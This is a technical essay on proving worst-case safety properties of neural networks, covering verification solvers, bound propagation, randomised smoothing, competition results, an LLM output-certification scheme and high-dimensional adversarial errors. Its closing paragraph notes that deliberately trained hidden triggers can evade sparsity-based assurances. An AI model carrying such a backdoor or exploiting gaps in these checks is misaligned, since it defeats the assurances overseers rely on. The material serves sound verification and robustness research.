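The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores on Pong, a simplified version of Pong and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree for simplified Pong never loses. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball, and the researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

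The tree itself plays the game, so the proof does not depend on how closely the tree imitates the network. The proof does require a formula for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such formula for the original Atari game, so they could check only that small disturbances would not change the tree's actions. For the pole, their safety check covers ten time steps of a linear approximation.

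The trees also take positions and speeds as inputs, not pixels. For the imaginary brake, engineers could verify a tree that uses the car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian to decide when to brake. But a camera network would still have to detect the pedestrian and measure the distance, and a proof about the tree would not cover the network's mistakes.

### Must a simple explanation fail somewhere?

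A general argument in Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) seems to rule out exact surrogates for complex models. Rao defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f and that people can understand. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

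Rao also finds that the complexity needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for functions of limited steepness. He concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. However, he notes that an explanation for a limited region can be much simpler than one for the whole model.

The basic theorem is correct, but it leaves open how many inputs g gets wrong, by how much, and whether the errors matter for safety. A network's size also reveals little about its Kolmogorov complexity. A much shorter program may compute exactly the same function as a network with a billion weights, and no general procedure can find the length of the shortest such program.

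*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that if readable rules could fully describe a language model, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written rule base researchers built in the 1980s. Expert systems proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the models' valuable abilities must lie in what rules cannot capture.

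This conclusion does not follow. The history shows that people could not write good enough rules by interviewing experts, but rules extracted from a trained model might be better. Bastani and colleagues' trees did that on three simple tasks. Cheng himself accepts that partial, local explanations can improve safety by narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

The argument from complexity is weakest when a safety claim concerns one narrow property. Suppose a huge network recommends a speed for a delivery robot, and a final step reduces any recommendation above 10 km/h to 10 km/h. The final output never exceeds 10 km/h, however complex the network is. The constant function g(x) = 10 is therefore a valid upper bound on that output, even though it imitates the network poorly.

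A worst-case claim concerns only the failure indicator. If the model never fails in the operating domain, the indicator is 0 everywhere in it, which is a very simple function. Rao's theorem therefore does not rule out a short, exact description of a safe model's failures. The difficulty is proving that the description is true, and the length of a proof is different from the length of the program that computes f.

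## How far do proofs over all inputs reach?

A computer can calculate a limit on a single unit's output from its weights, even if nobody can interpret them. We can use the same idea to prove worst-case claims about whole networks, but the calculation is much harder.

### Exact solvers

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers write this function as relu(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function of its inputs, and a standard method called linear programming can find the output's highest and lowest values. Repeating this for every combination of on and off units would give the exact range of the output, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

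In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that fixes a unit as on or off only when it has to. Each contradiction it finds rules out many combinations of on and off units. They tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for different pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

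The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools have since settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

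Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of logic puzzles. A method that was fast on every network would also be fast on every one of these puzzles. The competition includes 100 networks that each encode such a puzzle, with up to 100 yes-or-no variables.

### Passing ranges through the network

Bound propagation avoids the combinations by calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer. Its simplest version is interval arithmetic. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units both compute relu(x + 1), and the output is the first unit minus the second.

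1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2.
2. Each hidden unit therefore lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output is at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The true output is always 0. As with x − x earlier, the method treats two equal quantities as if they could differ.

Interval arithmetic can still find behaviour that random testing misses. A network could produce the jump in the 36-input model with a single unit, 100 × relu(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19), where x₁ to x₂₀ are the 20 jump inputs. One pass of interval arithmetic gives the exact output range, −4 to 104, whereas random testing would need about a million runs to hit the jump once. In a trained network, the same behaviour would probably involve many units whose effects partly cancel, so the calculated range would be much wider than the true one.

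The CROWN family of methods reduces the slack by bounding each unit's output with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants. One function is never above the unit's output, and the other is never below it. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so both units equal x + 1. The output is therefore bounded at (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0, with no slack.

The bounds are still loose when a unit can be either on or off. Suppose both units compute relu(x) instead. Interval arithmetic now gives an output range of −1 to 1. Between x = −1 and x = 1, relu(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2 and on or above the line ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − ax. With a = 0 or a = 1, this upper limit reaches 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With a = ½, it is ½ for every x, so the range shrinks to between −½ and ½. The original CROWN method sets the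 slopes by a fixed rule, while a later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

Splitting the domain removes the rest. If x is between −1 and 0, both units are off. If x is between 0 and 1, both equal x. The output is exactly 0 in each half, so it is 0 across the whole domain.

The computation needed for splitting can grow very quickly. Each unit the computer has to split can double the number of cases, so 20 such units can produce about a million. Splitting the inputs is practical only when there are few of them. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, but a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even halving each one would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. Verification tools therefore usually split units when they analyse images. They also discard any case as soon as its bounds are good enough, so they can often finish.

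Two networks that compute the same outputs can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, because the time a proof takes depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself. One set of competition problems uses existing networks that have been rewritten to compute exactly the same outputs but have more units that can be either on or off. In 2025, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 78% of these problems. Another tool, nnenum, which had settled every ACAS Xu problem, settled only 11%.

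### Lipschitz constants

It takes less computation to bound how quickly the whole network's output can change as its input changes. If the network's Lipschitz constant is K, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. The imaginary brake had a margin of 0.45 between its average detection score and the failure threshold. For an image with that margin and K = 10, no disturbance smaller than 0.045 could cause a failure.

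We can get an upper limit on K by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In the example with two copies of relu(x + 1), each of the two layers can stretch a distance by √2, so the limit is √2 × √2 = 2. The true constant is 0, because the output never changes. The overestimate compounds in deeper networks. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if each layer shrinks the directions that the previous one stretched.

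Engineers can keep this product small by limiting each layer's stretching factor during training. This strengthens the guarantee but restricts which functions the network can learn.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only black-box access, so it works on networks that are too large for the other methods. Engineers make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, run the classifier on them and use the most common answer instead of the classifier's answer for the original image. The noise added to each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

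Suppose the classifier gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every disturbance with a length below

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p, and the length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes it makes to the inputs.

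The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the evidence. Among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p, the one most sensitive to a shift in a given direction divides the inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. A shift of length r lowers its probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The lowered probability remains above ½ as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier with the same p loses more probability, so the proof doesn't require knowing how the real classifier works.

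With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with confidence 1−α. If all 100,000 noisy runs agree, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. Ten times as many runs would increase it to only about 1.09.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so engineers have to deploy that instead of the original. Certifying 30 camera frames a second with 100,000 runs each would take 3 million runs a second. More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the contents of the noisy images. The radius limits the combined change to all the pixels, so it allows less change per pixel as images get larger.

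### The current scale

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of what exact methods and bound propagation can do. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2025:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
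| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allowed every colour value to change by 1 of 255 levels. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had also left out the easy ones. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU is.

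Each proof for the image classifiers in the table covers one image and small changes to it. In another set of 100 problems, the changes come from moving a camera in a room by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but a robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Researchers propose problems that are challenging but feasible, and the participants vote on which ones enter the main track, so this result doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN could verify 94% of the networks in use. A deliberately simple tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting proved 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The gap is partly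 due to the simple tool running without a graphics processor.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a larger test, on six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and failed to finish 2,994 of them. The unfinished problems alone used almost 35 days of computing time. Two of the networks classified small photos, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2 of 255 levels:

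| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved correct for all allowed changes | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Undecided | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The wider network may be more robust than the standard one, even though it has been proved robust on a smaller share of images. Depending on the undecided images, its true share could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, while the standard network's could be from 66.0% to 72.6%. Someone making a safety argument could use only the lower ends of these ranges, and so would favour the standard network simply because its proofs finish more often.

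### Errors in the verifier

A proof removes the need to understand the network, but someone still has to trust the program that produced the proof. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and one early-stage tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug.

Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparably simple check for a claimed proof. The 2025 competition therefore included 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. One tool claimed to have proved 12 of them, and another claimed to have proved 18. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring every tool to output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. Such checks would matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. The runner-up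 in 2026, Vibecheck, is the product of two months' work with an AI coding assistant and had no incorrect results.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every intermediate result. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A safety argument therefore needs either a margin larger than the rounding error or a tool that accounts for rounding.

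The competition also shows that black-box searches can be much worse at supporting worst-case claims than methods that use a network's weights. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples and reports a property as true if none of the outputs violates it. Its developer says that such reports are not proofs. On 1,080 properties of small networks with 30 inputs, it reported at least 795 as true in 2025. α,β-CROWN, which uses the weights, proved 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's reports were wrong.

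### Bounding the distance from the truth

Verification tools check whether a network satisfies a stated property. When a network estimates a quantity, such as the aircraft braking distance discussed earlier, engineers also want to know how far the estimate can be from the true value. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, bound this error using the input's distance from the nearest training example.

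A simple version of the argument needs two Lipschitz constants, K for the network and K* for the true function. If the network's error at a training example is e, its error at a distance δ from that example is at most

e + (K + K*)δ.

Suppose the true braking distance and the network's estimate each change by at most 2 metres for every 1 km/h of speed. If the network is wrong by 1 metre at a training example, it is wrong by at most 1 + (2 + 2) × 3 = 13 metres at a speed 3 km/h higher, with everything else the same. The bound is tight near the training data and grows with distance from that data, so engineers can use it to tell when the network is extrapolating.

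Ataei and colleagues get tighter bounds from a network that passes each input through a small network of limited steepness, adds up the results and feeds them into splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. They place the joints between the pieces at training examples, where they know the true value, and calculate how far the curve can stray between joints. On real datasets such as property prices, the true values never fell outside the bounds.

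White-box access can provide a limit on K, but K* is a fact about the world that engineers have to assume unless they know it from physics. An earlier version of the method used rough rules to divide the assumed steepness among the parts of the network, and errors exceeded its supposedly worst-case bounds in up to 8.2% of cases.

### A bound for language models

The largest networks in these competitions are tiny compared with today's leading language models. Another kind of proof relies on a check on the model's output, so it doesn't require analysing the weights. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use such a check to limit the probability that a chatbot gives an off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

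They combine a capable language model with a much smaller guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the capable model gives answer y to prompt x, and let g(y) be the probability that the guide produces y without seeing any prompt. The system works as follows:

1. The capable model generates an answer y of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
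2. The system returns the answer if f(y | x) ≤ 2^(kn) × g(y), where k sets how strict the check is.
3. Otherwise it tries again, and it declines to answer after T failed attempts.

The probability that the system returns y is then at most

T × 2^(kn) × g(y).

The proof is short. On any one attempt, the system returns y only if the capable model generates it and the check accepts it. The model generates y with probability f(y | x), and the check accepts y only when that probability is at most 2^(kn) × g(y), so the system returns y with probability at most 2^(kn) × g(y). Over T attempts, the probability is at most T times this bound. The bound does not depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise it.

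Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens and the guide gives each one a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and one attempt, the system returns this answer with probability at most 4²⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a guide about a fortieth of its size. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as examples of forbidden output. They also tested the method on Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. On all three topics, when they set k so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic answers. In the medical test, the limit for most off-topic answers was at least 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unfiltered model gave the same answer to an ordinary prompt.

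A stricter limit rejects more good answers. The unfiltered model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. A limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the test set lowered the score to 66.7%, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%.

Each of these limits applies to only one exact answer, so they are weaker than they look. Emde and colleagues consider a chatbot that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if its owner can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. At that limit, any particular answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But a list of 1,000 forbidden answers could together appear about 315 times a year, and there are far more than 1,000 ways to phrase off-topic advice.

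Adding up the limits for all forbidden answers of n tokens gives T × 2^(kn) × q, where q is the probability that the guide writes one of them. With n = 20, k = 2 and one attempt, 2^(kn) is about 10¹². Keeping the total to 10⁻⁹ would therefore require q to be below 10⁻²¹, which nobody could confirm by sampling from the guide. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total, partly because nobody can describe the set of forbidden answers precisely, and they use a finite test set instead.

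### Stating what counts as harm

Faster computers and better algorithms would speed up proofs, but engineers would still have to work out what to prove. For the photo classifiers in the competition, researchers have no formula that defines which images contain a pedestrian, so they instead prove that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, such a proof only confirms that it also misses that pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

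A new street scene also needs a new proof. The 66.0% in the table above is the share of 10,000 test images for which a proof succeeded, and applying it to future images requires the same assumptions as applying any other test result. Each proof covers the worst case within a small neighbourhood around one image, but together the proofs support only a claim about rates across the whole operating domain.

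A larger set of images can be described with another network that generates them. In one competition problem, a generator with five inputs produces road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance. The property to prove is that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved it for nine ranges of inputs and found counterexamples for the other 12. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within those nine ranges, but engineers still have to show that real road images resemble them.

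Text presents a similar difficulty. The 1,080 problems that SobolBox did badly on come from an attempt to verify that a chatbot recognises certain messages, such as questions about whether it is human. A language model converts each message and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The property to be proved is that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around those points. A proof of this would not cover the language model, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

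Emde and colleagues' check limits off-topic answers, but an on-topic answer can still be harmful, such as a medical chatbot recommending ten times the safe dose of a drug. The guide also evaluates each answer without the question. In their example, a tax chatbot might answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a good answer about tax returns. They acknowledge that the guide often could not distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

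The best reply to this objection is that many useful components do have properties that engineers can state. Their inputs and outputs are physical quantities, so failure is a matter of inequalities:

- A network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last should not predict a longer life when the readings indicate more wear.
- A network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid should not overload any line.
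- A controller should never move a system from a safe state to an unsafe one.

For the last of these, the competition problems cover every possible state, with each state described by two to six numbers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The competition's new specification language lets engineers compare two runs of the same network, or two different networks, which makes properties like the first one easier to express.

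This reply shows that Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about missing specifications doesn't apply to every network. But it helps with a large opaque model only if a narrow component ultimately controls what the model can do, as the delivery robot's speed cap does. Engineers can build similar limits on doses, payments or access to files without defining harm in general, but each limit prevents only the hazard that someone anticipated and specified.

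## What goes wrong when a model has thousands of inputs?

A collision-avoidance network may have only five inputs, while a network that takes colour photos of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of either by running it on random test cases and counting the failures. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of cases and the failure rate itself, not on the number of inputs. Having thousands of inputs makes it harder to cover the whole input space, work out which inputs matter, or draw conclusions about cases that lie between the tests.

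### Covering and ranking the inputs

The simplest way to cover an input space is to try every point on a grid. With ten values per input, this takes 1,000 runs for 3 inputs and 10 billion runs for 10 inputs. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, it takes 10⁷⁸⁴ runs. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, it takes about 10²³⁶.

Ranking the inputs takes far less computation, because Jansen's estimator needs only N(d+1) runs. With N = 100,000, total indices for the 784 pixels take about 78 million runs, or 22 hours at 1,000 images a second. For the colour photo they take 15 billion runs, or almost six months.

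These figures assume that N can stay the same as d grows, which depends on the function. Hoyt and Owen calculated the sampling error for an extreme case, the product of d independent inputs that follow standard bell curves. To estimate the sum of its total indices to within about 10% with this method, N would have to be in the millions with 10 inputs and more than 100 billion with 20. Most of the products are close to zero, and a few enormous ones dominate the estimate. A trained network may behave much better than this, but an analyst cannot be sure of that in advance.

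Estimators that use existing data avoid the extra runs but miss the interactions. Portone and colleagues leave higher-order indices to future work, although they expect interactions to be important in the networks they studied.

Analysts can also save runs by treating a group of inputs as one. Dividing the digit image into 49 blocks of 16 pixels cuts the 78 million runs to 5 million. But a group's index gives no information about what happens inside the group. In the three-input example, where the brake's score was 2X₁ + X₂X₃, suppose an analyst combines clothing and background into one input called "appearance". The first-order and total indices of appearance are both 0.2, so the model seems to have no interactions. The analyst would learn that appearance matters, but not that the danger comes from dark clothes on a dark background or light clothes on a light one.

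### How many inputs act together?

The mean dimension summarises a model's interactions in one number. Let V_u be the variance that comes from the joint effect of a set of inputs u, and let |u| be the number of inputs in that set. Then

mean dimension = Σ |u| V_u / Var f(X) = T₁ + … + T_d.

The two expressions are equal because an interaction of k inputs adds its variance to k different total indices. The mean dimension is 1 for a model without interactions and d for a model that consists only of one interaction between all d inputs. According to *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), the calculation has the advantage of needing only black-box access, but the amount of computation it requires is a major drawback.

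Hoyt and Owen's digit classifier is a network trained on 60,000 images, which correctly identified 98.5% of 10,000 new ones. It has ten outputs, one for each digit. They measured the mean dimension of each output before and after the network's final step, called softmax, which exponentiates the ten scores and rescales them into probabilities. They drew every pixel independently, and repeated the analysis with 13 different distributions:

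| Source of each pixel's value | Mean dimension before softmax | Mean dimension after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white at random | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–18.69, and one estimate of 936 |
| A random shade of grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–9.90, and one estimate of 4,109 |
| The same pixel in random images of all digits | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| The same pixel in random images of one digit (ten versions) | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

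Before softmax, the network therefore seems to use its pixels mostly one or two at a time. (The paper's summary rounds the maximum to 2.0, the figure given earlier.) The values are higher after softmax because exponentiating a sum turns it into a product, which introduces many interactions. But softmax never changes which digit has the highest score, so the network makes the same decisions before and after it.

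The mean dimension thus depends on which output an analyst measures. In the 36-input model, where 20 inputs together cause a rare jump, the output has a mean dimension of about 1.09. The model's failure indicator has a mean dimension of 10, because each of the 20 jump inputs has a total target index of about 50%.

The estimates of 936 and 4,109, both for the digit 1 output, are impossible because a function of 784 inputs cannot have a mean dimension above 784. On random dots or greys, the network's probability for a 1 hardly varied, and dividing by such a tiny variance magnifies any sampling error. This happened even with N = 2 million, which takes about 1.6 billion runs of the network. The limit of 784 makes these two errors easy to spot, but it would not help anyone notice an estimate of 40 that should have been 4.

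The images in this experiment also look nothing like real ones. Even when all the pixels come from pictures of sevens, drawing them independently produces speckles instead of a clean pen stroke. Hoyt and Owen find it reassuring that the results before softmax were similar for all 13 distributions. But all 13 assume independent pixels, so the similar results cannot show what happens when pixels form strokes. Hoyt and Owen say that ways around this assumption would be valuable.

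*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) studies larger networks that classify colour photos from 3,072 inputs. It describes each photo as a mixture of patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across the collection, and varies those strengths instead of the pixels. The mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early network, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. It rose during training and then levelled off. It rose with depth from 6.14 for a ResNet with 18 layers to 7.65 for one with 50, but stayed close to 8 for those with 101 and 152 layers.

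These values are tiny compared with 3,072, but each pattern can cover the whole photo, so an interaction of eight patterns may involve every pixel. Uncorrelated inputs can also depend on one another. When Hahn and colleagues measured the layers inside LeNet-5, some averages were as low as 0.79, although a true mean dimension is never below 1. Remaining dependence between the patterns would explain this.

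A mean dimension close to 1, even if correct, does not rule out a large interaction. The digit classifier's highest mean dimension before softmax was 1.92. At that value, interactions of 100 or more pixels could still account for up to 0.9% of the variance, which is enough for the output to jump by ten standard deviations on roughly one image in 11,000. Hoyt and Owen say that there may be a few large high-order interactions, as long as they do not dominate.

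The mean dimension can even fall when an interaction involves more inputs. If the jump in the 36-input model needed 30 inputs instead of 20, it would be about 1,000 times rarer and the mean dimension would drop from 1.09 to about 1.0001, but an attacker could still cause the jump at will.

### Errors close to almost every input

In a space with many dimensions, a small set of errors can be close to nearly all inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Spheres* with an artificial task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A network has to classify each point by the sphere it is on.

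They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along the sphere in whatever direction made the network less accurate. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so the errors were much closer to typical inputs than those inputs were to each other.

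Their explanation starts from the shape of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of the sphere. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe, the average distance from a random point to this cap is about 1.2 times the radius. In 500 dimensions, the cap has to extend almost to the equator to contain 1% of the sphere, so the average distance is only about 0.1 times the radius.

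In general, if the network is right with probability p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. This limit applies to every possible model, however its errors are arranged. It also rises very slowly as the model improves. Doubling the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 in 500 dimensions requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their distances were always close to the limit.

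One of these designs is simple enough to analyse exactly. It makes no errors if 500 coefficients all lie within a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A claim that this network's error rate is at most one in a billion would be true, but a worst-case claim would be false because some inputs do cause errors, and no feasible amount of random testing would find one. With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect solution, so nearby errors are avoidable if a model can avoid errors altogether.

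Later theory extends the argument beyond spheres. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a similar result for image networks with random weights. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews theorems in which the probability of a nearby error approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. One of these theorems requires that no kind of image be packed too densely into a small part of the input space.

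Real photos probably violate that condition, because they fill only a tiny, structured part of the space of possible pixel values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain the errors people find near real images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that robustness depends on the dimension of what the network itself perceives, which different training methods can reduce, rather than on the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. If so, a network with 150,528 inputs need not have errors everywhere, but testers still cannot infer from a clean test record that its errors are far from the images they tested.

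### Less than one grey level per pixel

Randomised smoothing certifies a radius r for the length of the whole disturbance. If each of d input values changes by c, that length is c√d, so the certificate covers changes of up to r/√d in every value at once.

For a photo with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, √d is 388, so a radius of 1 allows every value to change by about 0.0026. Adjacent grey levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so the guarantee does not cover a change of one grey level in every value. The verification competition described earlier allowed changes of up to 2 levels in small photos with 3,072 values. Covering changes of that size requires a radius of 0.43 for the small photos and 3.0 for the larger one.

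A change to one area of an image can also exceed the radius. For example, a sticker of 10 × 10 pixels that alters 300 colour values by 0.5 each produces a change of length 8.7.

Adding more noise would increase the radius, but it would soon hide the picture. Suppose engineers want to allow a change of 8 grey levels in every value of the larger photo, and the most common answer has a probability of 99%. The noise then needs a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the full range from black to white.

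*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that other kinds of independent noise cannot avoid this problem. For example, a classifier might add up all d input values and compare the total with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√d, because most of the noise cancels. Changing every value by c moves the total by cd, with no cancellation, so the change exceeds the noise once c reaches roughly σ/√d. Smoothing's guarantee must hold for every classifier with the same answer probabilities, including this one.

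Kumar and colleagues also found that some alternatives are worse. If the noise in each value is spread evenly between −b and b, smoothing can certify only changes smaller than 2b/d per value. With b = 0.5, that is less than 0.000007 for the photo. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that varying the amount of noise from image to image also causes problems as the number of dimensions increases.

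*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit on the overall radius r that also contains a factor of 1/√d. The limit's other factor measures the length of the noise. For the usual bell-curve noise, that length grows in proportion to √d, so the two factors nearly cancel and the limit is about 5σ for images of any size. The severe loss comes from converting that radius into a change per pixel.

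These theorems limit only what smoothing can prove, so a real classifier may be far more robust. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds that the 1/√d limit applies to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct answer. A method that collects more information about the classifier could do better, but the one described in the paper takes 100 times as long. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to sampling the classifier under two kinds of noise as another possible remedy.

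### Do language models use only a few words at a time?

High-dimensional problems become much easier if a model's output depends on a few simple combinations of inputs. SPEX relied on this to build its surrogates, and several studies from 2026 provide more evidence for it. They measure the interaction of a set of words by masking words and comparing the outputs. For two words, it is

output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither.

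For example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner" in "He is a green hand", though neither word means that alone. Larger sets follow the same pattern of additions and subtractions, and adding up all the interactions reproduces the output for every masked version of the prompt.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest 3–5% of interactions were enough to closely match a language model's outputs across all masked versions of a question. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) likewise finds that a small set of strong interactions dominates the predictions. These findings are good evidence that an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt depends mostly on a modest number of word combinations.

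This kind of analysis is much weaker evidence that dangerous combinations are absent. Each analysis covers only masked versions of one prompt, so it cannot detect a combination that includes a word outside that prompt. It also takes 2ⁿ runs for n words, which is about 8,000 for 13 words and a million for 20. Researchers therefore merge words into phrases or keep the less informative ones fixed, and the analysis then misses any effect that depends on a fixed word.

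There is also a theorem about sparsity, but it assumes part of what a safety argument would need to show. Its first condition, as listed by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, is that interactions above a certain size have no effect. They consider this reasonable because a well-trained network is unlikely to learn such complicated patterns. But a hidden trigger is a complicated pattern that someone deliberately trained the network to learn.

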